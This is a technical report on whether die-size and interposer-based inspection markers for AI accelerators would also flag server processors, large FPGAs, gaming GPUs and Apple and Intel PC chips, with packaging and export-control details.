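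AMD's EPYC Venice has about 2,030 mm² of silicon, based on Chips and Cheese's measurements. That is more than the two dies of Nvidia's B200 would total even if each were at the reticle limit. Only Venice's compute dies count as leading-edge. Its I/O dies use a 6 nm process, according to *AMD发布第六代 EPYC Venice CPU* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Memory bandwidth probably explains why AMD stopped using ordinary substrate wiring. The same article gives Venice up to 1.6 TB/s, and XPU.pub calculates that this is 2.7 times the previous generation's peak. The memory controllers are on the I/O dies, so all of that data has to cross to the compute dies. Shared among eight of them, it comes to

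1.6 TB/s ÷ 8 = 200 GB/s per compute die

before counting traffic between cores on different dies. Denser wiring can carry this over a shorter edge and with less energy.

In another release on the same day, AMD (2026) identified the packaging as Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB). The release doesn't explain how the bridge works, but AMD used an earlier version in its MI250X accelerator. As with EMIB, a small silicon bridge sits beneath the edges of two neighbouring dies. Unlike EMIB's bridge, it lies on top of the package substrate, inside a thin moulded layer. Copper pillars beside it in the same layer connect the dies to the substrate. Signals between the dies travel through the bridge's fine wires, while power and signals leaving the package go through the pillars.

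Since the bridge is above the substrate, the supplier doesn't have to cut cavities in the substrate, and AMD can use a standard one. The packaging company can also build the moulded layer with wafer-processing equipment, which aligns parts more precisely than a substrate factory can. AMD is developing this wafer-based version with the Taiwanese packaging companies ASE and SPIL. AMD and a third company, PTI, have qualified a version built on large rectangular panels.

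### Whether Venice uses EFB or CoWoS-L

Some trade reports name a different packaging technology for Venice. TrendForce's article on server processors lists CoWoS-L. Its later article, *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026), is more cautious, citing a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that some high-end models will use it. AMD's own statements support EFB. The company's packaging release specifically links EFB to Venice, while its release about TSMC's 2 nm process mentions CoWoS-L only as a technology used across AMD's "broader AI and data center portfolio". That portfolio includes the MI455X accelerator, which uses CoWoS-L.

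Loose terminology may have added to the confusion. Morgan Stanley (2026) counts AMD's Venice orders at ASE and SPIL as "CoWoS bookings", although CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own packaging, so a reader could easily conclude that Venice used TSMC's packaging. EFB is the confirmed packaging for Venice, but AMD hasn't ruled out CoWoS-L for a few top models.

Either CoWoS or EFB would trigger an interposer marker that covers silicon bridges, but the choice affects which factories an inspector has to visit. If CoWoS had no real alternative, as Koopmanschap and Barten found, inspections could concentrate on TSMC. DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026) reports that the industry sees EFB as an attempt to create an alternative, because CoWoS capacity is scarce and AMD has limited access to it. If that works, the same plants could also package accelerators with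 EFB, which the MI250X already uses, and an inspector who watched only CoWoS lines would miss them.

### Nvidia's Vera

According to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, Vera's 3 nm compute die is at the reticle limit, the largest size a lithography machine can print, and has 91 cores, of which the finished product uses 88. The three spares serve the same purpose as the spare processing blocks on the H100.

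Vera's compute die, though large, didn't have room for everything Nvidia wanted. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company moved the memory controllers and I/O to separate chiplets, putting six dies on a single interposer. ServeTheHome had earlier counted the compute die, four memory chiplets, one I/O chiplet and two spacers (blank pieces that fill gaps in the layout) in a photograph of the open package. The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type, and sits on replaceable modules outside the package. Industry reports say the packaging is CoWoS-R, which uses an organic interposer. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but it would make sense for a chip that doesn't need the very dense wiring of HBM.

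Both markers flag Vera, and restricting them to leading-edge wafers doesn't help. Its effect on precision is easiest to see in Nvidia's standard rack, which holds 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 Veras and 36 NVLink switches. An interposer marker would flag the accelerators and the Veras:

72 ÷ (72 + 36) = 67%

A die-size marker applied to finished packages would have the same precision if the switch die were smaller than 600 mm². If the switch die were larger, only 72 of the 144 flagged packages would be accelerators, a precision of 50%. Counting dies on wafers instead would give higher precision, because each Rubin has two large dies. The marker would then flag 144 accelerator dies and at most 72 others, for a precision of at least 67%.

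An inspector could subtract one Vera for every two Rubins, but only while Nvidia sells them together. According to TrendForce, Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it would also sell Vera on its own. Nvidia's older Grace processor is even harder to assign to one use. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia now packages Grace's large single die with a networking die to make BlueField-4, a chip that manages network traffic and storage. An inspector who recognised a Grace wafer at the fab therefore couldn't tell what kind of product it would become.

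| Processor | Processor and I/O dies | Largest die | Packaging | 600 mm² test | Interposer marker, including bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC before Venice | Up to 16 compute, 1 I/O | About 400 mm² | Ordinary substrate | Fails | Not flagged |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | 2 | About 760 mm² | EMIB | Passes | Flagged |
| Intel Xeon 6, high-performance cores | Up to 3 compute, plus I/O | About 600 mm² | EMIB | Borderline | Flagged |
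| IBM Telum II | 1 | 600 mm² | Ordinary substrate | Passes | Not flagged |
| AMD Venice, 256 cores | 8 compute, 2 I/O | 353 to over 375 mm² | EFB | Fails | Flagged |
| Nvidia Vera | 1 compute, 4 memory, 1 I/O | Near the reticle limit | Interposer | Passes | Flagged |

### Processors with high-bandwidth memory

Venice and Vera have no HBM, so checking for HBM is a promising way to tell them from accelerators. But a few server processors have used it, mostly for scientific simulations that spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Fujitsu's A64FX, which powers the Fugaku supercomputer, entered service in 2020 with four HBM stacks totaling 32 GB on a CoWoS interposer. Intel followed in 2023 with Xeon Max, a version of Sapphire Rapids in which EMIB connects the four processor dies to 64 GB of HBM. An interposer marker would flag both processors, but the 600 mm² test wouldn't, because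 their dies are around 400 mm².

None of the main server lines now entering the market uses HBM. Venice takes ordinary DDR5 memory modules, and its planned low-power relative, Verano, will use LPDDR5X like Vera. At least one processor outside the main lines does use HBM, a custom EPYC that AMD makes for Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers. These servers have about 450 GB of HBM shared among four processors, so each processor has more than the H100's 80 GB. A threshold on HBM capacity that excluded Broadcom's Jericho 4 would probably still flag this processor. Its layout probably wouldn't distinguish it from an AI accelerator either, because the chip appears to reuse the MI300 package with processor chiplets in place of the GPU ones.

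### When processors and accelerators share a packaging plant

Packaging companies already handle both server processors and AI accelerators. Morgan Stanley's figures list ASE as a packager of Venice and some of Amazon's Trainium3 accelerators. According to an earlier Morgan Stanley note, reported by SemiMedia (2025), Nvidia booked capacity at ASE and Amkor, another packaging company, for products including Vera. An inspector at one of these plants could see processors and accelerators go through the same equipment in the same week.

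A die-area threshold may not separate AMD's server processors from its AI accelerators at the fab. Chips and Cheese estimates that each compute die in the MI455X accelerator measures 140 to 160 mm², compared with 165 mm² for the Venice server processor. TSMC makes both on its 2 nm process. An inspector who had the exact dimensions of both designs could still tell the wafers apart.

The packages look much less alike. The MI455X has compute dies bonded on top of two base dies of about 747 mm² each, with 12 HBM stacks around them. Venice has no HBM, and its eight similar compute dies lie side by side with two I/O dies.

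| Package | Layout of the main dies | Largest die | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Venice, 256 cores | 8 compute dies beside 2 I/O dies | 353 to over 375 mm² | None |
| Nvidia Vera | 1 compute die with 5 smaller chiplets | Near the reticle limit | None |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 large dies with smaller I/O chiplets | Near the reticle limit | 8 |
| AMD MI455X | Compute dies stacked on 2 base dies, plus 2 I/O dies | About 747 mm² | 12 |

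The inspector would have to identify the HBM correctly, because small rectangles beside a large die can be something else. Chips and Cheese saw eight small dies next to Venice's I/O dies and thought they were either structural silicon or capacitors to steady the power supply. Vera's four memory chiplets, which hold memory controllers but no memory, are even easier to mistake for HBM. An X-ray from the side would distinguish HBM by showing whether a rectangle is a single die or a stack. On an interposer line, the inspector could also identify HBM sites before the memory is attached by looking for their dense patches of contacts.

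Interposer area is a weaker guide. At about 120 mm² per HBM stack, the MI455X needs at least

(2 × 747) + (2 × 220) + (12 × 120) ≈ 3,370 mm²

for its base dies, I/O dies and memory, compared with about 2,030 mm² for the main dies in Venice. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that interposers of 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 mm², are in volume production for AI customers. A package that large is very likely an accelerator today. But an H100 needs only about 1,530 mm² for its processor and memory, less than Venice, so an area threshold that excluded Venice would also miss older or smaller accelerators.

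The number of dies alone does little to distinguish server processors from AI accelerators. Venice models with fewer cores can have fewer compute dies, and accelerators range from one die to more than a dozen. Die size and layout are more useful, but an observer who didn't check for HBM would mistake Vera's compute die for an accelerator's.

A marker that required both 2.5D packaging and HBM would therefore exclude Venice and Vera but keep every accelerator in the table. It would also give designers who wanted to avoid inspection a reason to choose other memory, an option Nvidia has already considered for commercial reasons. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia first designed Rubin CPX, an accelerator for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, around GDDR7 graphics memory, which was cheaper and avoided 2.5D packaging. Nvidia later began exploring versions with HBM as other memory became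 more expensive.

The package determines how much an inspector could see after assembly. *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* reports that seams between Vera's dies were visible on Nvidia's assembled board. Large metal heat spreaders covered the two Rubin accelerators beside it, and Tom's Hardware couldn't determine the size of the dies underneath.

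## Large FPGAs built from several dies on an interposer

The largest field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers configure after manufacture, consist of several dies joined by 2.5D packaging. Xilinx, which invented the FPGA, was selling these multi-die FPGAs years before AI accelerators used the same packaging. AMD bought Xilinx in 2022. Using an interposer as the marker would flag all of these FPGAs, while using die size would miss at least some.

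### Why buyers want the largest device

An FPGA consists mostly of small logic cells and the wires between them. The main part of a cell is a look-up table, a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. Six inputs have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so 64 stored bits can replace any simple logic circuit with six inputs and one output. Other stored bits set the switches that connect the wires. The customer loads a file with all these bits, and the chip then works as the circuit the customer designed.

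This flexibility takes up a lot of silicon. Gaitonde (2023), in *AMD Next-Generation FPGA Built From Chiplets*, calls this a "programmability tax". FPGAs therefore suit products that sell in small numbers or may need to change, such as equipment for testing a communications standard that isn't final yet.

Chip designers want the largest FPGAs more than any other customers do. Before they send a design to the factory, they load it into a group of FPGAs, a process called emulation, so they can look for errors and start writing the chip's software. An error in the finished chip can delay the product and cost millions of dollars in new photomasks, so designers will pay a high price for an FPGA that helps prevent one.

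A larger FPGA lets engineers split a design into fewer pieces. Signals between pieces must pass from one package to another through a limited number of pins. Lakka (2012), in *Xilinx SSI Technology Concept to Silicon Development Overview*, shows that Xilinx's largest FPGA had 364 input/output connections per 1,000 logic cells in 1995 and 2 in 2008. If 20,000 signals must cross between two FPGAs connected through 1,000 pins, each pin must carry 20 signals in turn. Electronic Design's *Virtex-7 uses 2.5-D technology to deliver 6.8 billion transistors* notes that this sharing adds delay and uses more power.

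### Virtex-7 2000T and the origin of CoWoS

Xilinx began working on ways to join dies in 2006, according to *3D-IC Technologies and 3D FPGA* (Wu, 2015). In October 2011, it announced the first shipments of the resulting chip, the Virtex-7 2000T (Xilinx, 2011). The chip had 6.8 billion transistors and nearly 2 million logic cells, about twice as many cells as the largest single-die FPGA on the same 28 nm process.

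In a 2012 presentation for Xilinx, Madden explained why an FPGA was the first logic product of this kind. It could be divided naturally at its long internal wires, its customers cared about size, and Xilinx didn't depend on another company's dies. An accelerator with HBM, by contrast, needs a memory maker to supply stacks that fit.

EEJournal's *With 18.5 million logic cells, AMD’s Versal VP1902 Premium Adaptive SoC becomes* reports that Xilinx and TSMC developed the 2000T's interposer together and that TSMC turned the technology into a standard product, CoWoS. CoWoS, now associated with AI chips, therefore began on an FPGA that was not designed for AI.

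Xilinx was probably the first CoWoS customer. TSMC's timeline lists the 2000T and a related Xilinx chip as the CoWoS customer products of 2012, and a joint release from TSMC (2013) and Xilinx dates volume production of the 2000T to early 2013. Chiang, a former TSMC executive who promoted CoWoS, recalled that Huawei was the first to embrace it, mainly for GPU chips (TrendForce, 2023). The company records are better evidence than a memory from years later, though Chiang may have meant the first customer to adopt CoWoS widely.

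Chiang's story about Qualcomm helps explain why CoWoS started with expensive chips. A Qualcomm executive told him the price would have to fall to one cent per square millimetre, at which the 2000T's interposer of about 775 mm² would have cost about $7.75. A few dollars per chip mattered much more to a maker of phone chips than to a company buying FPGAs to avoid a failed chip design.

### Three dies or four

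Accounts also differ on how many logic dies the 2000T has. EEJournal gives three. Lakka's slides show four, although the last one lists "Chips: 5", apparently because it includes the interposer. *Multiple Dice Working as One* (Nasiri, Shaikh and colleagues, 2016), a study of the device's wiring in Xilinx's design software, describes four identical dies. Four is almost certainly right. Three may come from the Virtex-7 HT, a related device with three logic dies and separate dies for its fastest links.

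The four dies have to fit on the interposer, so each can measure at most

775 ÷ 4 ≈ 194 mm²

and Nasiri and colleagues assume only 84 mm² (7 by 12 mm) in their calculations. Either way, the dies are far below the 600 mm² threshold. A die-size marker would flag the 2000T only if the inspector mistakenly measured the interposer.

### How stacked silicon interconnect works

Xilinx calls its method stacked silicon interconnect. The company designs one logic die and places copies of it side by side. It can sell devices of different sizes by changing the number of copies, without paying for another set of masks.

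The 2000T's interposer has four layers of wiring, and TSMC made it on an old 65 nm process. Each logic die sits face down and connects to the interposer through thousands of microbumps, tiny solder contacts 45 micrometres apart. A signal to the next die travels down through a microbump, along a wire in the interposer and up through another microbump. Vertical connections in the interposer carry power and outside signals between the dies and larger solder bumps on the package substrate below.

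Nasiri and colleagues counted 280 groups of 48 wires at each boundary between dies, or 13,440 wires. With one microbump per wire, the contacts along one edge of a die need

13,440 × (0.045 mm)² ≈ 27 mm²

The interposer carries only about 23% of the wires that would cross the same line inside a single die. A signal takes about 1 nanosecond to cross between dies, compared with 0.125 to 0.25 nanoseconds for a typical wire within a die. Design software therefore places closely connected parts of a circuit on the same die where possible. In simulations of a two-die FPGA, the extra nanosecond made circuits 11% slower on average.

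Server processors can connect their dies through an ordinary substrate, as AMD's EPYC did for years, because their designers can bundle data into fewer, faster links. FPGA customers, however, expect the wires to continue from one die to the next. Wu says this requires 10,000 to 15,000 connections between each pair of dies and considers that impractical on an ordinary substrate. Makers of multi-die FPGAs are therefore unlikely to abandon 2.5D packaging, so an interposer marker will keep flagging them.

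Splitting a large die into smaller ones helps most when a manufacturing process is new and defects are common. Nasiri and colleagues compare a single 600 mm² die with four of 150 mm² each. At one defect per square centimetre, a wafer yields on average 0.3 working large dies, but enough small ones for about 27 complete devices. At a tenth of that defect rate, it yields 67 large dies, or enough small ones for 105 devices. Xilinx could therefore sell its largest FPGA before a single die of the same size was practical to make.

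### VP1902, the largest FPGA

AMD's current emulation chip is the Versal Premium VP1902. AMD (2023) announced it in June 2023 and planned to start production in the first half of 2024. It has 18.5 million logic cells, more than nine times as many as the 2000T, spread across four identical dies made on a 7 nm process. Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, which sell chip-design tools, worked with AMD to support it.

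The VP1902's dies form a two-by-two square, while the previous model, the VU19P, had four in a row. A signal needs to cross at most two die boundaries in the square, compared with three in the row. AMD had also moved the input/output circuits to the edges of the device, because they no longer shrink much with each new process and had become obstacles in the middle. In a row of four, the two middle dies would have had little outside edge for these circuits. Gaitonde reports that the square needs up to 40% fewer wiring tracks.

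AMD hasn't published the die area, but Gaitonde's slides give the device an outline of 54 by 45 mm:

54 × 45 = 2,430 mm²

Dividing by four gives at most 608 mm² per die, including the gaps between the dies and the margin around them. If these total just 1 mm in each direction, each die measures about 583 mm². The VP1902 therefore probably narrowly fails the 600 mm² test. A marker restricted to leading-edge wafers would exclude it anyway.

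The transistor count is also unpublished. Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx Introduces World’s Largest FPGA With 35 Billion Transistors* gives the count for the VU19P, which has 8.9 million logic cells. At the same ratio, the VP1902 would have

35 billion × (18.5 ÷ 8.9) ≈ 73 billion

or about 18 billion per die. The real number may be higher, because the newer chip has a built-in data network and memory controllers that customers previously had to build out of logic cells.

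Even the VP1902 is too small for the biggest designs. According to AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC*, it has 2,328 general-purpose input/output connections, or one for every 8,000 logic cells, so connections are even scarcer relative to logic than they were in 2008. In an example from Gaitonde, a signal path that needed four VU19Ps had three links between packages and 12 crossings between dies. On two VP1902s, the same path has one link and four crossings.

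### Altera's bridges and FPGAs with high-bandwidth memory

Altera, Xilinx's main rival, uses silicon bridges called EMIB instead of a full interposer. Its Stratix 10 GX 10M, launched in 2019 when Altera was part of Intel, has 10.2 million logic elements, Altera's term for logic cells. CDRinfo reports that several EMIB bridges carry tens of thousands of connections between the chip's two FPGA dies. An inspector would have to measure the dies to know whether they pass the 600 mm² test, but their 14 nm process is much too old to count as leading-edge.

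The Stratix 10 MX uses EMIB to attach 8 or 16 GB of HBM to an FPGA die. Some of AMD's Versal chips also have HBM. A marker that required both 2.5D packaging and HBM would still flag these chips, but the Stratix 10 MX has so little HBM that a capacity threshold could exclude it along with Broadcom's router chips.

| FPGA | Process | Logic dies | Largest die | Packaging | 600 mm² test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
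| Virtex-7 2000T | 28 nm | 4 | Under 194 mm² | CoWoS | Fails |
| VP1902 | 7 nm | 4 | Roughly 580 to 608 mm² (estimate) | Silicon interposer | Probably fails |
| Stratix 10 GX 10M | 14 nm | 2 | Unknown | EMIB | Unknown |
| Stratix 10 MX | 14 nm | 1 | Unknown | EMIB, with HBM | Unknown |

### Versal devices with AI engines

Some Versal chips contain circuits designed for AI arithmetic. *Xilinx Adaptive Compute Acceleration Platform* (Gaide, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2019) describes a 7 nm design with an array of "AI Engines" along the top edge of the die, intended for work such as machine learning and wireless signal processing. Other chips in the family have input/output circuits or more logic cells there instead. The VP1902 has no AI Engines.

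The US government controls exports of the most powerful of these devices. AMD's annual report for 2023 lists the Versal VC2802 and VE2802, alongside the MI250 and MI300X accelerators, as products AMD can't ship to China without a licence. Two smaller devices, the VC2602 and VE2602, require 25 days' notice to the US government. The annual report for 2025, which AMD published in February 2026, still lists "certain AMD Versal FPGAs" as needing a licence.

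Under the export rule, a chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 1,600 or more can need a licence if its score is high for its die area. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 16,000. The VC2802 and VE2802 reach roughly 200 trillion with their AI engines, which is high for an FPGA, but a company would need about ten of them to match one H100, an older accelerator.

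The VP1902 has far more silicon and much less arithmetic. It has 6,864 blocks for multiplication. If each one multiplied and added three pairs of 8-bit numbers per cycle at 1 GHz, the total would be

6,864 × 3 × 2 × 1 billion ≈ 41 trillion operations per second

or about 2% of the H100's speed, from nearly three times as much silicon. Customers could build more multipliers out of logic cells, but the total would still be far below the H100's. A rule based on total silicon area would flag the VP1902 long before a smaller Versal chip with AI engines, although the smaller chip is the one that needs an export licence.

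The VE2802 isn't an AI accelerator under the definition used here, because it belongs to a series that AMD designed for running models in equipment outside data centres. The VC2802 is harder to classify because it comes from the AI Core series, and customers can use it in servers for AI or for other signal processing. An inspector should list such devices separately and count them by their computing power, because counting each as a full accelerator would overstate the total.

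Customers can also run AI on FPGAs that have no AI engines, though the lack of them limits how much AI work the chip can do. Altera sells software that maps trained models onto ordinary FPGAs, mainly for robots and other autonomous machines (Altera, 2026).

### Telling an FPGA from an accelerator at the factory

An inspector at the packaging plant could distinguish the VP1902 from the current accelerators in the earlier comparison because it has four identical dies in a square and no HBM around them. Nvidia's B200 also has matching dies, but it has only two, and HBM stacks surround them.

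An inspector at the fab would find an image of a sample die more useful than its outline. An FPGA has long columns of logic cells, memory and multipliers, and Gaide and colleagues describe a pattern of columns that repeats at regular intervals across a Versal device. Accelerators also have repeated blocks, but large arithmetic units take up much more of their area. Xilinx built the 2000T from four copies of one die design, so an inspector would need to examine only one die to recognise all four.

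The customer's name is a strong clue that a wafer is for FPGAs if the customer is Altera, which makes only FPGAs. It is a weak clue for AMD, whose annual report for 2025 confirms that TSMC makes both its FPGAs and its high-performance processors. An inspector would need to know which AMD product a wafer was for and check that the label was correct.

The simplest check is for an inspector to load a small circuit of their choosing, such as a counter, onto a finished sample and see whether it runs. An accelerator labelled as an FPGA would fail because its circuits are fixed. The test takes little time and doesn't require AMD or Altera to hand over design files. Xilinx accounts for only a small share of CoWoS wafers today, so inspectors would have few samples to test.

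## Gaming graphics chips and large personal-computer processors

A graphics processing unit (GPU) computes the colours of millions of pixels at once, so its designers fill the die with copies of one simple processing block. AI models need the same kind of parallel arithmetic, and Nvidia developed its accelerators from its graphics chips. Nvidia's largest gaming die is nearly as big as an accelerator die, so a die-size marker would flag it.

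### The largest gaming dies

Nvidia's top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, uses the GB202 die. Nvidia reports that the die has 92.2 billion transistors, measures 750 mm², and is made on a custom process in TSMC's 5 nm family. About 70 of these dies fit on a wafer, compared with 63 for the H100.

The GB202 can't be distinguished from an accelerator by transistor density either. It has 123 million transistors per mm², and each B200 die has between 121 and 130 million.

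The next die down, the GB203, has 45.6 billion transistors in 378 mm², and Nvidia sells it in the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti. AMD's Radeon RX 9070 has a die of 356.5 mm², according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. Therefore, only Nvidia's top gaming die exceeds a 600 mm² threshold in the current generation.

| Nvidia die | Sold in | Process | Transistors | Area | 600 mm² test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
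| GB202 | RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 | TSMC, 5 nm class | 92.2 billion | 750 mm² | Passes |
| GB203 | RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti | TSMC, 5 nm class | 45.6 billion | 378 mm² | Fails |
| AD102 (2022) | RTX 4090, L40S | TSMC, 5 nm class | 76.3 billion | 608.5 mm² | Passes |
| GA102 (2020) | RTX 3090, RTX 3080 | Samsung, 8 nm | 28.3 billion | 628.4 mm² | Passes |

A threshold of 770 mm² would exclude all four and still flag the H100. But it would miss AMD's MI455X, whose largest die is about 747 mm², and Nvidia could make its next gaming die larger. That die may not be released soon. On 1 December 2026, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* still repeated rumours of a 2028 release.

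Published figures for the GB202's size aren't precise enough for an inspector to identify the chip by its exact size. *NVIDIA GB202 “Blackwell” 760mm² GPU die shot revealed*, a news report reposted by harlan4096 (2025), quotes 761 mm² from a manager at the graphics-card maker ASUS. An extra 0.1 mm of silicon along each edge would explain the difference, so the inspector would need a reference sample measured in the same way.

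### Why graphics memory needs no interposer

The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory. Its 16 memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor package, and each has 32 data wires. At 28 Gb/s per wire, the total is

16 × 32 × 28 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s

The B200 gets 8 TB/s from eight stacks of HBM, each with 1,024 data wires running at about 8 Gb/s. That is 8,192 wires in total, each slower than the gaming card's 512. An ordinary package substrate and circuit board have room for 512 wires, but not for 8,192.

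Fast signals are harder to read after travelling several centimetres across a board, and they use more energy per bit. GDDR7 uses three voltage levels instead of the four used by the previous generation, GDDR6X. The levels are further apart, so the receiver is less likely to misread them, but each signal carries less data.

The GB202 has one die and no HBM, so it doesn't need 2.5D packaging. An interposer marker wouldn't flag it, though it would have flagged some older gaming cards. AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, from 2015, had HBM on a silicon interposer beside a 596 mm² die, just under the size threshold. The Radeon RX 7900 XTX, from 2022, connected a main die to six smaller ones through a dense organic wiring layer.

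### One die for gaming cards, workstations and servers

Nvidia also puts the GB202 in the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. Nvidia lists 96 GB of GDDR7 for the workstation versions, three times as much as the RTX 5090. Companies use a server version for running AI models as well as for graphics.

The full die has 192 processing blocks. The RTX PRO 6000 uses 188 of them and the RTX 5090 uses 170, so a die with too many faults for the professional card can still go into a gaming card. Nvidia can't sort the dies this way until after the wafer test, so when an inspector measures a freshly finished wafer, even Nvidia may not know which product each die will go into.

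In the previous generation, the AD102 die also went into both a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and a data-centre card for AI and graphics, the L40S. Nvidia's L4, a smaller data-centre card for running AI models and processing video, uses the same small die (294.5 mm²) as the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card. Neither marker would flag the L4, so it is a false negative for both if AI is its main purpose.

A die image would show the GB202's graphics circuits, such as those for ray tracing and display output, which would distinguish it from a B200. It wouldn't show whether the chip will go into a gaming card or a server card. An inspector could tell once the chip is mounted on a board, because the server version has three times the memory of the RTX 5090 and no fans of its own. But many companies assemble gaming cards, so an inspector would have far more sites to visit.

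### Whether a gaming die is a false positive

The RTX 5090 is far less capable than a current accelerator. At the lowest precision both chips support, its peak speed is 3,352 trillion operations per second, compared with 20,000 trillion for the B200. Six RTX 5090s would have about the same peak speed as one B200 but would need 4,500 mm² of silicon instead of roughly 1,700 mm².

| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
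|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 3,352 trillion | 20,000 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB GDDR7 | 192 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other GPUs | About 0.13 TB/s (PCI Express) | 1.8 TB/s (NVLink) |

The slow link matters most for training large models, which requires GPUs to exchange data constantly. A gaming card is much better suited to running a model that fits in its own memory. In Nvidia's test with FLUX.dev, an image-generating model, the RTX 5090 made an image in just over five seconds and the RTX 4090 took 15. The 5090 used 4-bit numbers and the 4090 used 16-bit numbers, so much of the speedup came from the lower precision.

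Some of the performance gap between the RTX 4090 and AI accelerators comes from how Nvidia configures the card. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32-bit form. The RTX 4090 can do 165 trillion of these operations per second, half as many as when it adds in 16-bit form. The L40S uses the same die design, the AD102, and reaches about 362 trillion. An inspector who judged the AD102 by its gaming card would therefore underestimate what the chip can do.

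The US government has also treated the two cards differently. When it announced new export controls in October 2023, Nvidia (2023) listed the RTX 4090 among the affected products, along with the H100 and L40S. A week later, the government brought the controls into force early for chips that had a score of at least 4,800 and were "designed or marketed for datacenters", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). That article names the L40S but not the RTX 4090.

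This is the same speed-times-bits score that applies to FPGAs. Nvidia's figures for 8-bit operations give

RTX 4090: 661 × 8 ≈ 5,300

RTX 5090: 838 × 8 ≈ 6,700

RTX 5080: 450 × 8 ≈ 3,600

The 2023 rule exempted most consumer chips, but *Nvidia said the new export controls were effective immediately* reports that a few high-end gaming chips still required notification to the government. The RTX 5080 scores below 4,800 and isn't sold for data centres, so the controls don't apply to it. A data-centre card with the same die and speed could need a licence, because its score is high for its die area.

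In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, began reviewing licence applications for exports to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits. The change covers only direct exports from the United States. The government still refuses most other shipments to China, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*.

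Nvidia made the RTX 5090D for the Chinese market, using a GB202 die physically identical to the one in the RTX 5090. A later version, the 5090D V2, has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB. Воробьев (2026) found in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* that it was only about 5% slower than the RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions, and that the restrictions mattered mainly for AI. An inspector at a fab couldn't see any of these differences.

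Workshops in China have also converted gaming cards for AI servers by moving RTX 4090 chips onto new boards with 48 GB of memory. In the United States, the retailer Micro Center now asks RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they won't export the card. According to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), these checks follow federal guidance but don't appear to be a legal requirement.

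A GB202 die in a gaming card counts as a false positive, but the same wafer can also supply AI servers, so ignoring the die would be a mistake. An inspector could record GB202 wafers separately, ask Nvidia how many dies went into each product, and check the answer against board makers' orders. Counting each die as a full accelerator would overstate the computing power about sixfold.

### Apple's largest Mac processors

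Apple puts the processor cores, GPU and AI circuits of a Mac into one package. Of the several chip sizes it sells, the Max is the second largest, and the largest, the Ultra, joins two Max chips. The M1 Max, from 2021, measures about 430 mm². Two of them total about 860 mm², so Apple could hardly have made the M1 Ultra as a single die.

Apple didn't publish the area of the M3 Max, which has 92 billion transistors on one 3 nm die. Its A17 Pro phone chip, made on the same process, has 19 billion transistors in about 104 mm², or 183 million per mm². At that density, the M3 Max would measure

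92,000 million ÷ 183 million ≈ 500 mm²

The same method works well for the M1 Max, whose density is within a few percent of that of the phone chip from its generation. The M3 Max therefore probably falls short of the 600 mm² threshold, though by less than most consumer chips do.

Apple (2026) announced the newest Ultra, the M5 Ultra, on 25 August. Each M5 Max now consists of two dies, so the Ultra has four. Apple hasn't published the dies' areas, but each is probably well under 600 mm², because the M5 Max has as many GPU cores as the M3 Max and splits its circuits between two dies.

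Apple calls the connection between Max chips UltraFusion. It described the M1 Ultra's version as a silicon interposer carrying more than 10,000 signals, while outside analysts identified a small silicon bridge under the adjoining edges of the dies. Both designs count as 2.5D packaging. In the M5 Ultra, UltraFusion carries over 4.4 TB/s between dies. An interposer marker that also covers bridges would almost certainly flag the M5 Ultra.

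The M5 Max is harder to classify than the Ultra. Before the launch, Wccftech reported that Apple would use an interposer between the two Max chips in an Ultra but bond the CPU and GPU blocks within each Max directly, copper to copper. Apple hasn't confirmed this. If the CPU and GPU dies lie side by side on a dense wiring layer, the M5 Max also has 2.5D packaging. Its classification could matter more than the Ultra's, since Apple sells Max chips in laptops as well as desktops.

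The M5 Ultra supports up to 512 GB of memory, more than twice as much as the B200. Apple calls this "high-bandwidth unified memory", but it is almost certainly a low-power type like that in Nvidia's Vera, with no HBM stacks. Its bandwidth is 1.2 TB/s, 15% of the B200's. A threshold on memory capacity would flag this desktop processor unless the rule counted only HBM.

Apple promotes the M5 Ultra for running language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It is still a personal-computer processor, so it is a false positive, although a company could connect many of these chips to run models.

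### Intel's laptop processors

Using interposers as a marker could flag far more Intel laptops than Apple computers. Since the Meteor Lake generation of 2023, Intel has built many of its Core Ultra processors from small dies placed side by side on a thin silicon base. Intel calls this Foveros and markets it as 3D stacking, because the dies sit on top of another piece of silicon. But in Meteor Lake, the base mainly carries wiring between the dies, so it works as an interposer.

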